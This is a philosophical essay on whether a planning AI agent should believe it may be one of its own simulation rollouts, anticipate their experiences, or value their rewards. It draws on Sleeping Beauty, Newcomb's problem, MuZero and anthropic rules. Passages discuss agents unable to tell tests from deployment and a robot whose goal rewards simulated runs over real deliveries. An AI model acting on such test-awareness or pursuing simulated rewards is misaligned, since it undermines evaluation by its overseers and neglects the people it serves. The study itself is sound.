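# Whether an AI Agent Should Count the Outcomes of Its Own Simulations as Experiences It Will Have

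## The question, and the argument for answering yes

An artificial agent that plans by simulation runs a model of the world forward before it acts, to see where each course of action leads. What happens next depends partly on what the agent does, so a good model has to include the agent. The agent then runs computations that resemble the one it uses to make its real decisions. This raises the philosophical question of whether the agent should think that it may be one of those simulations, expect to have the experiences in them, or count their rewards as its own.

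A delivery robot reaches a fork in the road. One branch crosses a bridge, which is quick but sometimes closed, and the other goes the long way round. The robot earns a reward of 1 if its parcel arrives on time and 0 if it does not. Before moving, it simulates the trip nine times in a detailed model of the streets, the traffic and its own control program. Every trial starts with the camera images and log that the robot has in memory now, and runs until the parcel arrives or the time is up. The robot saves only the reward from each trial and deletes the rest. It then compares the two routes and drives off. In total, ten runs begin at this fork, nine in the model and one on the street.

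Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, use the word "agent" for any decision-making system that can run on a computer, from a short script to a large language model, and this report uses it in the same broad sense. An agent's policy is the rule that gives its action, or the probabilities of its actions, for every history of observations. A self-simulation is a computation in which an agent works out what it would do in some situation under its own policy, and what would follow. A rollout is one simulated course of events, which an agent runs during planning and usually discards once it has recorded the result. The robot's nine trials are rollouts, and they are also self-simulations because the robot's actions in them come from its own policy.

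### Belief, anticipation and value

The opening problem contains three questions. The first, about belief, is whether the current run might be one of the nine. The second, about anticipation, is whether the robot, when it launches a rollout, should expect to experience what happens there, including a skid on the simulated bridge. The third, about value, is whether a parcel delivered in a rollout counts towards the robot's goal or only provides information about the bridge.

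An agent's belief about whether it is in a simulation does not settle whether it cares about simulated outcomes or expects to experience them. Kovarik and colleagues study agents that cannot tell whether they are in a simulation but are assumed to care only about their effect on the real world. They take no stance on whether anyone should care about virtual events for their own sake, though they note that the philosopher David Chalmers argues we should. Now suppose an engineer defines the robot's goal as the total reward that its policy earns in any run, simulated or not. That robot counts its rollouts even when it knows it is on the street. This gives it an awkward incentive, because nine easy rollouts are worth more to it than delivering one parcel. A robot that is sure it is the original can also still wonder, as it starts a rollout, where it will find itself next.

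The belief question is peculiar because the robot may know everything about the world, including that ten runs begin at the fork, how the model works and what each run contains, and still not know which run this is. Philosophers call beliefs about who, where or when one is "self-locating", to distinguish them from beliefs about what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* illustrates the idea with John Perry's example of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, who reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. However much he reads, he may not realise that he is Lingens and that this is the library described. Kovarik and colleagues stress how much this differs from the familiar worry that human life is a simulation. A person who learned they were in a simulation would have to revise their whole picture of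 the world, whereas an AI agent could already have that picture right and lack only its own position in it.

The standard test case for self-locating belief is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her once, on tails twice, and after each waking a drug makes her forget it. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? One answer is 1/2, because the coin is fair and she knew she would wake, so she learns nothing new by waking. The other is 1/3, because over many repetitions only a third of the wakings follow heads. *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) defended 1/3, and the two answers are now called halfing and thirding. The robot's case is simpler than Beauty's in one respect, because the number of runs does not depend on a coin toss. If the robot tossed a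 coin to decide whether to plan at all, the dispute between halfers and thirders would apply to it in full.

### The argument in four steps

The case for answering yes to all three questions goes like this.

1. Some self-simulations carry out the agent's own decision process. A rollout that runs the robot's control program on the robot's memory does the same work as the real run.
2. From the inside, nothing tells such a simulation apart from the real run.
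3. An agent that cannot tell which of several runs it is in should spread its credence (its degree of belief) over all of them. If the robot spreads it evenly, which is only one of the rules on offer, it should be nine-tenths confident that it is in the model.
4. What an agent may be, or may become, it should anticipate and count. So the robot should expect the simulated experiences and treat the simulated rewards as its own.

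Each step can fail while the others stand, and they rest on quite different considerations.

Step 1 is easier to grant for software than for people. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Neal (2026) considers how closely a simulation would have to follow a person's thoughts to predict a decision with near certainty. The simulator would need very detailed measurements of the person's brain and body, and a model of the room that covers even whether a pencil lead breaks. On current physics, the copy could never be perfect, because nobody can duplicate a quantum state without disturbing it. Digital computers, however, are designed to copy their own states exactly, so a program running on one can be copied perfectly. Neal also assumes functionalism, roughly the view that a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of, and infers that a detailed simulation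 of a person would itself be conscious.

Some planners take a shortcut and use a small network that has learned to guess the robot's moves. The rollout then doesn't run the robot's full decision process, so the robot has much less reason to suspect that it is inside a rollout.

The main support for step 2 is an argument by Kovarik and colleagues that an AI agent knows its surroundings only through a stream of bits, which a programmer can in principle make look the same whether it comes from the real world or from a model. The agent need not be conscious for this to apply. Developers routinely test and simulate quite simple agents that cannot tell a test from deployment, and such agents would be justified in doubting where they are. In practice, the difficulty of making a convincing simulation probably rises steeply with how much contact the agent has with the world. For an agent with direct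 access to its owner's online bank account, for instance, the programmer would need a convincing replica of the bank.

The same work also reveals a weakness in the nine-rollout example. Kovarik and colleagues imagine two agents about to play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Before choosing, the agents watch a simulation of themselves playing. If the simulated players have no simulation to watch, an agent that has just watched one knows that it is real. Kovarik and colleagues therefore let the simulated players watch simulations too, and so on, with a small chance (say 1%) at each level that the device refuses to simulate, so that the nesting eventually ends.

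The robot faces the same difficulty. Before planning starts, all ten runs look alike. But if its rollouts skip the planning stage, a robot that remembers nine results can work out that it is on the street. The doubt can affect the robot's choice only if it lasts until the robot picks a branch. Running rollouts inside rollouts would preserve the doubt but multiply the runs. It is simpler for the model to give each simulated robot a made-up planning record that the robot cannot tell from a genuine one. We will assume from here on that the model does this, so the count stays at ten.

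The best-known defence of step 3 is Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil, safe in a battlestation on the moon, receives a message from his enemies. They have created a duplicate of him in a replica of the station, where the duplicate is having the same experiences and reading the same message, and they will torture the duplicate unless he performs the actions of surrender. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should now be exactly as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr. Evil, because two predicaments deserve equal credence if they belong to the same possible world and are subjectively indistinguishable. This principle gives nobody a reason to take seriously the idea of being a brain in a vat, since that predicament belongs to a different possible world. The robot's ten runs all take place in one world, so the principle applies to them, provided that "same evidence"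 can stand in for "same experience" for a machine that may have no experiences.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects to the principle on the grounds that rules of this type usually confuse risk with uncertainty by assigning a definite probability where the agent has no basis for one. He adds that they tend to produce incoherent views in some paradoxical cases. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011) tries to find the right decision in such problems without first settling the probabilities. If that works, the robot could know how to act at the fork even if step 3 remained in dispute.

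Step 4 has the least argument behind it. It looks natural in the Dr. Evil story because Dr. Evil can suffer, the threatened torture lies in the future of whoever is reading the message, and he fears that he may be that person. A rollout may contain no suffering or enjoyment, only a 1 or a 0 in a planning record. And the robot's uncertainty about which run this is does not by itself imply that it will move from one run into another.

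The argument for yes needs the original agent to care how its simulation fares, but in the two works that examine simulated agents most closely, the simulation cares about the original or its world. Neal assumes that a simulated person wants the real one to do well, even though the simulated person's existence presumably ends soon after they decide. He finds it bizarre that someone would care nothing for the real person when their thoughts are nearly identical to that person's and they are never sure of not being that person. The simulated players of Kovarik and colleagues likewise care only about results in the real world. Uncertainty about which one it is does not by itself give the original a reason to care how the simulation fares. The argument also needs a premise about what is worth wanting.

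### Who runs the simulation, and why

Much also depends on the purpose of the simulation. A predictor may simulate an agent to find out what it will do, and then act on the result. The simulated choice then has its own effect on the real world, through the predictor. An agent may also simulate itself to plan, as the robot does. The simulated choice then affects the world only through the record that the real run consults, and the agent itself decides how many simulations to run. Finally, an agent may simulate itself to create further lives for the sake of the experiences in them, perhaps pleasant lives that continue after its original hardware has stopped. These simulations need not inform any decision.

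Intuitions about one of these cases are a poor guide to the others. Someone who plans to continue in a simulation has an obvious interest in what it will be like there. The robot has no such plan. It runs its nine rollouts only to learn about a bridge, and a reliable traffic report could replace them all. The arguments for taking seriously the thought "I may be a simulation", meanwhile, come mostly from discussions of predictors, and of one puzzle in particular.

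### Newcomb's problem and three standards of choice

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969, an agent sees a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A highly accurate predictor has already forecast the choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast that the agent would take that box alone. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts that Nozick saw two seemingly valid ways to reason about the problem. The first favors taking only the opaque box, because an agent that takes both will most likely find the opaque one empty. The second favors taking both, because the contents are already in place and, whatever they are, the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone.

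Evidential decision theory (EDT) supports the first line of reasoning. An EDT agent picks the act that would be the best news, counting everything the act is evidence for. Taking one box is evidence that it contains a million, so the agent takes one box.

Causal decision theory (CDT) supports the second. The agent picks the act with the best expected effects and holds fixed whatever the act does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the relevant dependence of outcomes on acts as "causal rather than merely evidential". Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the boxes, so it takes both and gets $1,000 more than it otherwise would have.

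A further standard is the ex ante optimal policy, the one with the highest expected payoff as judged before the agent finds itself in the situation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give one-boxing as the ex ante optimal policy in Newcomb's problem, with the caveat that it can matter how early the policy is judged. If the predictor worked from the agent's DNA at birth, a causal reasoner planning at any time after birth would still choose to take both boxes. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore judge policies ex ante in the evidential way, counting what a policy indicates as well as what it causes.

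CDT and EDT disagree here because the prediction and the choice are connected without either causing the other. Choices made by copies of one program are linked in the same way. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes two robots with the same source code and the same past experiences. Each controls both bodies or only its own, depending on where one draws the boundary around "yourself". If a modeller assumes that other things depend on the agent's present choice only through its effects (a no-entanglement assumption), the disagreement disappears, and so does much of the puzzle about the robots.

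Neal argues that near-perfect prediction of human choices in Newcomb's problem would require simulating the person's thoughts, so the person deciding cannot tell whether the decision takes place in the room or in the predictor's computer. He points out that writers on the problem, including David Lewis in 1979, had described prediction by replica for decades, often without noticing this consequence. It matters for CDT because a choice inside the simulation causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty. An agent that thinks it may be the simulated person therefore has a causal reason to take one box. The robot's rollouts have the same general kind of effect, since a simulated trip over the bridge that ends well makes the real robot more likely to take the bridge.

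## Which computations could contain the agent

The robot at the fork could be inside a rollout only if the rollout runs the robot's decision process and gives it the same evidence it would have on the street. Planning programs make many calculations about their own future behaviour, and most of these calculations fail at least one of the two conditions. The table lists five kinds of calculation, from least to most like the agent.

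| Computation | Does it run the agent's decision process? | Does it have the agent's evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Stored value estimate | No | No |
| Statistical prediction of the agent's action | No | A few features of it |
| Rollout in a compressed learned model | Only a cheap stand-in | A summary |
| Rollout that calls the real policy | Yes, or a large part of it | Only if the model supplies it |
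| Full emulation with the same inputs | Yes | Yes |

### From a stored number to a full emulation

A stored value estimate is a number that represents how well things usually go from a given situation, such as 0.8 for this fork on a dry morning. The number depends on the robot's policy, since a robot that drove worse would earn less reward. But the robot doesn't weigh the bridge against the long way when it looks the number up.

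A statistical prediction comes a little closer to containing the agent. Suppose an engineer finds from the records of a thousand trips that the robot takes the bridge on 95% of dry mornings. A formula based on those records predicts the robot's choice from the weather and the hour. It may be very accurate, but it contains none of the steps by which the robot chooses.

Compressed rollouts are harder to judge, and the game-playing program MuZero is a good example. MuZero plans with three functions that it has learned from experience:

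- a representation function *h*, which turns the observations so far into a hidden state, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ);
- a dynamics function *g*, which takes a hidden state and an action and gives the next hidden state and a reward, (sᵏ, rᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ);
- a prediction function *f*, which gives probabilities for the next action and an estimate of future reward, (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

A tree search uses these functions to try out many sequences of moves. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, explains that the hidden state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it" and serves only to predict policies, values and rewards. *Combining Off and On-Policy Training in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the original observations need not be recoverable from it. An imagined position in MuZero's search may therefore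 lack much of what the program would observe if it reached that position.

MuZero's search also leaves out most of how it decides. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) separates the policy prior, which is the quick output of *f*, from the behaviour policy, which runs the whole tree search and then acts. According to *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), the prior only guides the search, and MuZero draws its real move from the search's result. Each imagined line of play ends with a learned value estimate, which is close to a stored number, instead of further play. The rollouts therefore contain only a rough approximation of MuZero's own decisions.

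MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, had better evidence in its simulations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that AlphaZero was given the rules of its games and searched through true game states, so an imagined chess position contained everything the real position would. But its search also relied on a quick policy prior, as MuZero's later did, so a simulation can have the right evidence without running the full decision process. The program as a whole picks MuZero's moves, so it is hard to see why the prediction function alone should count as the agent. If it did, the case for step 1 would be stronger, because MuZero applies that function to both the real present and imagined futures.

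The robot's nine trials are rollouts that call the real policy, but it still matters which decisions the planner leaves to that policy. Many planners set the first move themselves so they can compare the options, and use the policy only for later moves. In such a rollout, the simulated robot doesn't choose at the fork, and only its later choices resemble the real robot's. The robot in our example does choose its road in each trial, but it works from a made-up planning record instead of doing the planning. Each trial therefore runs only the last part of the decision, which turns a planning record into a choice of road. The run on the street includes the same part, so the argument's first step holds for the choice at the fork, but not for the planning that normally comes before it.

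A full emulation runs all of an agent's computations, including its planning, on the same inputs. An agent that tries to emulate itself this way faces a regress, because the emulated agent also plans by emulating itself. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) uses a similar regress to argue that no computer inside the universe can simulate that universe exactly, because the simulated computer would also have to simulate the universe, including itself. *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion. It uses Kleene's second recursion theorem, which guarantees, roughly, that a program can work with a complete description of itself, to prove that it is mathematically possible that we are a simulation running on a computer we operate.

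The proof doesn't help a planner that needs an answer before the light changes. A deterministic program whose first step is always to run itself to the end on the same inputs never reaches its second step. A usable planner has to stop the nesting somewhere, either at random, as in the nested games of Kovarik and colleagues, or by using a made-up record, as the robot's model does. An outside predictor doesn't have this problem, because the agent's planning need not include the predictor. In practice, then, full emulations of an agent are mostly run by others, and the agent's simulations of itself will usually be less complete.

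*Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* describes a self-simulation in which there would be two identical instances of us, and it calls the question of which is "really us" meaningless. Asking which of the ten runs is the real robot may be meaningless too, but the robot can still ask whether this run will move an actual parcel. That question has an answer, because only one of the ten runs does.

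### Does accurate prediction require a mind?

Whether a computation has experiences is a further question from whether it repeats the agent's decision. Neal connects the two through the accuracy of prediction. He says that much prediction needs no simulation, and imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor forecasts people's choices with 80% accuracy. The predictor might use church membership lists, library loans, bowling scores or restaurant bills to predict that each person will do what most similar people have done. The townspeople have no reason to suspect that they are inside the predictor's records.

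This method fails when the predictor needs to be right 9,999 times in 10,000. Some people's choices depend on small things, such as whether a certain memory happens to surface while they are thinking. To predict these choices, the predictor needs very fine detail, perhaps down to the strengths of single synapses, and at that level no earlier person is similar enough to predict from. The predictor has to know how brains work and then calculate what this person's brain will do. Neal therefore holds that only a simulation of the person's thoughts could predict so accurately. If functionalism is true, that simulation would be conscious.

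Whether a simulation could contain the agent depends heavily on the functionalist premise. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, argues that we have no good reason to believe that minds can run on just any material. Brains combine the firing of single cells with large-scale electrical rhythms, and he thinks the exact timing of both probably matters to experience. A computer can represent those rhythms by writing numbers to memory very quickly, but he thinks this doesn't produce the rhythms themselves. He accepts that he cannot prove the functionalist wrong. Neal also mentions that a detailed simulation might be a "zombie", the philosophers' term for something that acts like a conscious person but has no experience. A person who knew they were conscious would then know that they were not the simulation, and Neal thinks they should treat its prediction like one based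 on library loans.

These doubts weaken the case for simulated people much more than the case for simulated robots. A person has a brain and the simulation runs on a chip, so anyone who thinks the material matters can distinguish the two. The robot's control program runs on a chip both on the street and in the rollout. If chips cannot support experience, neither run has any, and the robot can't use the presence of experience to work out that it is on the street. The two runs still differ in timing, and the street robot has wheels and a camera, but these differences are much smaller than the difference between a brain and a computer.

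Neal treats artificial agents separately from his main argument, and requires the participants in the standard Newcomb problem to be human. He notes that a predictor could run an exact copy of an AI participant on a faster machine, in the same artificial surroundings, and get a perfect prediction before the original starts to deliberate. This would only work if the surroundings were closed off from outside input, such as a video feed. He calls the AI case an interesting but different problem, and says it is not clear that an AI should make the same decision as a human. He also leaves open whether the original and its copy would be two conscious beings or one.

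An accurate prediction of a software agent is not in itself evidence that the predictor simulated it, because software can often be predicted in other ways. Suppose the robot's program contains a rule that sends it over the bridge whenever the battery is below 20%. Anyone who reads that rule and checks the battery can predict the robot perfectly without running anything that resembles its other thinking. The predictor only needs a method that works for this program, even though no general method can work out from the code what every possible program will do. Neal's argument is about people whose thoughts are hard to predict by any method shorter than simulating them. It may extend to an AI agent whose reasoning is similarly hard to predict.

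*Nonperson predicate* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a test that an advanced AI could apply to computations before running them, to avoid creating and discarding large numbers of sapient programs inside itself. The test returns either "Don't know" or "Definitely not a person". It may return "Don't know" for many harmless programs, but it must never return "Definitely not a person" for a program that is a person. Stored values and simple formulas should pass easily. To be useful, the test must also clear some complex programs, which is harder. According to a passage quoted by Butnaru, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, these include programs that "acceptably model future versions of the AI". Butnaru adds that the test must not itself create a mind while checking for one.

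### Making the same choice without the same experience

Whether the predictor simulates the agent may not matter for the agent's decision. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with a prediction even when nobody has simulated the agent. They reason that whether an agent identifies with something ought to depend only on that thing's behavioural or functional properties. If the agent believes that something is bound to act exactly as it does, it could treat that thing as an exact copy of itself.

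This suits the way they set up decision problems. They call the parts of the world that depend on the agent's policy "dependants", and give each one a function that turns the agent's policy into the dependant's policy. If the function leaves the policy unchanged, the dependant is in effect a copy of the agent. The set-up doesn't specify what anyone observes, so it doesn't distinguish exact copies, which have all the agent's observations, from what Cooper and colleagues call decision-theoretic copies, which act as the agent does in all relevant situations. For example, the engineer who reads the battery rule could write a one-line program that has no camera images or log but is a decision-theoretic copy of the robot when the robot's battery is low.

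The reply is convincing about choice but weaker about belief. If the one-line program always gives the robot's answer, then a robot that chooses the bridge can be sure that the program's answer is the bridge too. The robot has reason to take this into account whether or not the program feels anything. But the robot at the fork is looking at camera images, and the program isn't looking at anything, so the robot has evidence that it is not the program. Saying that it might still "be" the program seems to mean only that it should choose as if it were deciding for both.

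One argument for the stronger reading is that it is simpler. Decision theory already needs an account of which things depend on an agent's choice, and using the same account to determine where the agent might be avoids a separate theory of consciousness. But simplicity favors a theory only if the theory fits the case, and the stronger reading implies that an agent could find itself in a table lookup.

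On a functionalist view, a simulation could also have experiences without making the same choice as the real agent. Neal thinks it likely that someone could in principle simulate a person closely enough to create a conscious being much like them. But with some people, the simulation would still have a significant chance of choosing differently, because a small inaccuracy can tip a finely balanced decision. So a rollout might be conscious even if it doesn't reliably predict what the real agent will do, and a formula that predicts this perfectly might not be conscious. When the robot chooses a road, the match between choices may be all that matters, but whether it should anticipate feeling a skid on the simulated bridge depends on whether the simulation is conscious.

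### One experience or two

Suppose that a rollout has experiences, and that the planner runs it twice with every detail the same. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether this would produce two experiences or one. He calls the two-experience view Duplication and the one-experience view Unification. On Unification, the second run adds another physical process behind the same experience, but no new experience.

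Bostrom favours Duplication. He points out that if Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would create no additional pain, so suffering would be no reason to object to it. If the universe is also infinite, as he thinks quite likely, every possible state of a human brain would occur somewhere whatever we did, and nobody could ever cause any pain or pleasure. Unification would also make it hard to learn from observation. In an infinite universe, some observers wrongly measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 3.1 kelvin when the true value is 2.7. Normally we can say that such mistakes are rare, but if each exact experience counts only once, the mistaken ones are as numerous as the correct ones.

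Bruno (2008), in a mailing-list reply, objects that the ethical argument is "wishful thinking", and that ethics can survive even if every experience exists, because some histories are rarer than others. The objection has some force against the argument from pain, since an unwelcome conclusion can be true. It is weaker against the argument from measurement, which relies on the fact that we can learn about the world, not on what we want to be true. Bostrom found only one explicit defender of Unification in print, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, and a surgeon who swaps their parts piece by piece until all the matter has changed places. He inferred that you must have been on both sides from the start, because there is no point at which you would move across the table. Bostrom answers that there are two streams of experience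 throughout, whichever brain one says has moved.

We need a rule for counting the runs of a duplicated program, and Bostrom derives one by imagining a conscious program running on a computer made of copper wires. He first draws an imaginary plane along the length of every wire, then slides a thin insulating sheet into that plane, and finally moves the two halves of the computer apart. Drawing the plane changes nothing, and moving the halves apart only separates two things that already work independently. So the second experience must begin when the insulation goes in, because from then on the halves could respond independently to different inputs.

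The same rule helps answer some apparent counterexamples to Duplication. In the forum thread *Are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life?*, a commenter compares two identical runs of a person with a single run on a computer whose transistors are twice the normal size. The larger transistors intuitively add nothing, which suggests that a second run adds nothing either. On Bostrom's account, the big transistor is like the wire before the insulation is added, since its halves cannot compute separately. Neal raises a similar puzzle about a computer that performs every operation twice to catch hardware errors. If the machine combines the paired results after each small step, Bostrom's reasoning gives one experience, because no separate strand lasts long enough to support a second. If it runs two complete copies and compares them only at the end, his reasoning gives two.

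A planner that runs nine rollouts side by side on one chip would therefore have nine runs by this test, provided each could have gone differently with different inputs. If a planner detected that two rollouts were identical, computed one and saved the result twice, those two would count as one run. The count need not be a whole number. Bostrom considers a computer whose components follow their rules only with some probability, but which happens to get through the program without an error. He sees no sharp point at which such a machine stops counting as running the program as its parts become less reliable, and suggests it might produce, say, 0.85 of an experience. The experience would feel the same, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person is in pain than when two are.

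The robot's trials are useful because the traffic differs between them. An exact duplicate would give it no new information about the bridge, so it has little reason to run one. If the runs have experiences, Unification implies that they share a single experience while they are identical, and have separate experiences once a bus appears in one trial but not in another. Duplication implies that their experiences are separate from the start.

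## How likely the agent is to be one of its own simulations

The argument's third step is easiest to apply when the robot knows that ten runs begin at the fork. It is harder to apply when the robot doesn't know how many runs there are. Suppose the planner flips a fair coin to decide whether to run nine rollouts or none. If it runs none, it fills the robot's planning record with old results, so the record looks the same either way. The robot knows all this and is about to choose a road. How confident should it be that it is in a rollout?

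### Two rules for counting

The two best-known rules both count observer-moments. An observer-moment is one observer at one time, with the evidence it has then. Each of the robot's runs counts as one at the moment of choosing, whether or not anything in it is conscious. Both rules start from a prior, pr(W), the agent's credence in each possible world W before it considers its own place in that world. Here the coin sets the prior at 1/2 for each outcome.

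Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy, writes both rules as formulas. Let n(W) be the number of observer-moments in W that have the agent's evidence. Let r(W) be the number in the agent's "reference class", the set from which the agent treats itself as a random draw. The agent's new credence in W is then:

- on the self-indication assumption (SIA), p(W) = pr(W) × n(W) / Σ [pr(V) × n(V)];
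- on the self-sampling assumption (SSA), p(W) = pr(W) × n(W)/r(W) / Σ [pr(V) × n(V)/r(V)].

The sums run over every world V that the agent thinks possible, and they only make the credences add up to 1. Under SIA, a world gains credence from containing more observer-moments with the agent's evidence, whereas under SSA it gains credence only if those observer-moments make up a larger fraction of the reference class. Under either rule, the agent then divides its credence in each world equally among the observer-moments in it that share the agent's evidence.

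For now, let the reference class be the runs at this fork today.

| | No rollouts | Nine rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs with the robot's evidence (n) | 1 | 10 |
| Runs in the reference class (r) | 1 | 10 |
| Credence on SSA | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Credence on SIA | 1/11 | 10/11 |

If the planner ran rollouts, nine of the ten runs are in the model. On SSA, the robot's credence that it is in a rollout is 1/2 × 9/10 = 0.45. On SIA, it is 10/11 × 9/10 = 9/11, or about 0.82. SSA and SIA disagree in the same way in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where SSA leads to the halfer answer and SIA to the thirder answer.

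### How evidence changes the answer

Now suppose the real camera always produces a faint noise pattern, the model reproduces it in only 1% of rollouts, and the robot sees it. On SIA, the real run has a total weight of 1 (1/2 from each outcome of the coin), and the rollouts together have a weight of 1/2 × 9 × 0.01 = 0.045. The robot's credence that it is in a rollout drops from 82% to 0.045/1.045, or about 4%. On SSA, it drops from 45% to about 0.8%.

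The pattern divides the odds of being in a rollout by 100 under either rule, whereas switching from SSA to SIA multiplies them by only 5.5. For an engineer who wants the robot to know whether it is in a rollout, studying the camera noise would therefore be more useful than settling which rule is correct.

That advice holds only for a small planner. If the coin flip determined whether there were 9,000 rollouts or none, a robot that saw the pattern would still be 98% confident under SIA that it was in a rollout. Under SSA it would be about 1% confident, because adding rollouts to a world can never raise the robot's credence in that world above its prior.

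Thomas (2024) argues in *Simulation Expectation* that discovering simulations raises the odds of being simulated only if simulated people are more likely than unsimulated people to make the discovery. Bostrom, by contrast, has claimed that someone who found many simulations running in their world should become confident that they were simulated too. But unsimulated people may be the ones more likely to make the discovery. In Thomas's example, people in the original world create 100 simulated worlds, each of which contains 100 more, so about 99% of all the worlds contain no simulations. Before the discovery, the original is one of 10,101 worlds a person could be in. Finding simulations narrows these to the 101 worlds that contain any, including the original, which makes it more likely that the person is unsimulated.

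Thomas allows that the question may be more complicated when the simulations contain exact duplicates of the person who finds them, as they do in the robot's case. Suppose the robot reads a message saying that its planner has run nine rollouts. If every run, real or simulated, receives the message, the robot's credence that it is in a rollout rises to 0.9 on both rules. If only the robot on the street can receive it, that credence falls to zero. The robot therefore needs to know both how many runs there are and which of them would have received the message.

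### What belongs in the reference class

SSA's answers depend on the reference class, and nobody has a convincing account of what belongs in it. In one of Carlsmith's cases, God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates one person in a white room and nine chimpanzees in the jungle, and on tails he creates ten people in white rooms. On SIA, a person who wakes in a white room should have a credence of 1/11 in heads. On SSA, their credence should be 1/11 if chimpanzees belong to the reference class and 1/2 if they don't.

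For the robot, the equivalent of the chimpanzees is a small computation that doesn't run its full decision process. Suppose that whenever the planner runs its nine detailed rollouts, it also runs 990 compressed ones that work from a short summary of the camera images. The robot can see full images, so it knows it is not in a compressed rollout. Under SIA, the probability that it is in a detailed rollout is still 82%, because the compressed rollouts have no effect. Under SSA, the probability is 45% if the compressed rollouts are outside the reference class. If they are inside it, only 10 of the 1,000 runs in that world have the robot's evidence, and the probability falls to about 0.9%.

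Including the robot's other trips in the class has the opposite effect. If the class already contains thousands of runs from other days, nine more hardly change its size. The fraction n/r then grows almost in proportion to n, and SSA gives nearly the same 82% as SIA. SSA's 45% therefore depends on counting only today's runs.

The least arbitrary reference class would contain only the observer-moments that share the agent's evidence. Carlsmith shows why SSA cannot use it. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people however it lands, but gives a red jacket to only one of them on heads and to all ten on tails. Someone who sees that their own jacket is red should think tails ten times as likely as heads. But if the class contains only people with that evidence, they make up 100% of it in both worlds, so SSA leaves the probability of tails at 1/2. SIA gives the right answer without a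 reference class, because there are ten times as many people with red jackets on tails.

### The case for SIA, and its cost

A good rule should not make a planner think that it can influence the traffic by choosing how many rollouts to run. Carlsmith objects that SSA can lead to beliefs of this kind. In his example, someone in a red jacket, alone in the world, watches a boulder roll towards a puppy. They have a button that would create a trillion people in blue jackets, and they firmly resolve to press it unless the boulder swerves. If everyone belongs to the reference class, SSA makes them confident that the boulder will swerve, since otherwise they would be the only person in red among a trillion in blue. In the same way, a robot using SSA could resolve to run a million obviously artificial rollouts if it found the bridge closed, and so become confident that the bridge was open.

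The robot's original coin toss has a milder version of the problem. Suppose an engineer truthfully tells the robot that it is the one on the street. The engineer thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the planner ran rollouts, because the coin was fair. On SIA the robot now agrees. On SSA, if it updates in the usual way, it puts the chance at 1/11, because it had thought it was much less likely to be the real robot if there were rollouts. The robot and the engineer know the same things about the coin, so it is hard to see why they should disagree.

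A theorem in Thomas's paper links these beliefs. Suppose an agent knows only that it belongs to some class of people, some simulated and some not. Its odds of being simulated must be at least as great as the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people, given that it is unsimulated. On SIA, a robot that supposes it is on the street gives rollouts a 1/2 chance, so it expects 4.5 rollouts for the one real run. Odds of 4.5 to 1 correspond to a credence of 9/11. On SSA, the same supposition leads it to give rollouts a 1/11 chance, so it expects 9/11 of a rollout, which corresponds to a credence of 0.45. A robot that keeps a credence of 0.45 and agrees with the engineer must give up either ordinary conditional probability or the even split among the runs in one world.

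SIA has a serious problem of its own, called the Presumptuous Philosopher. Physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between two theories. One implies that the universe contains a trillion observers, the other a trillion trillion, and the evidence so far supports them equally. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because the second theory is a trillion times more likely. Even if earlier results favoured the smaller universe by a thousand to one, she would still bet heavily on the larger one.

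A robot that accepts SIA can be just as presumptuous about its own software. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that its planner is running a billion indistinguishable rollouts, and that otherwise there are none. SIA makes it 99.9% confident that the planner is running the billion rollouts. Knowing the limits of its hardware would help, but a simulated robot may have false beliefs about the hardware it runs on.

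Carlsmith agrees that this is a very bad result, but suggests that we consider accepting it because SSA produces conclusions just as extreme. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that humanity will die out after 200 billion people have lived, and a 90% chance that it will last for 200 trillion. If all humans are in the reference class, SSA raises the chance of early extinction to about 99%, because we would be a much larger fraction of the smaller total. SIA avoids this conclusion, but if an agent gives any credence to the idea that the universe contains infinitely many observers like itself, SIA makes it certain of that idea, and counting observers no longer works. I think the comparison favours SIA when the number of possible runs is modest and known, as it is at the fork, and gives much less guidance when the number has no obvious limit.

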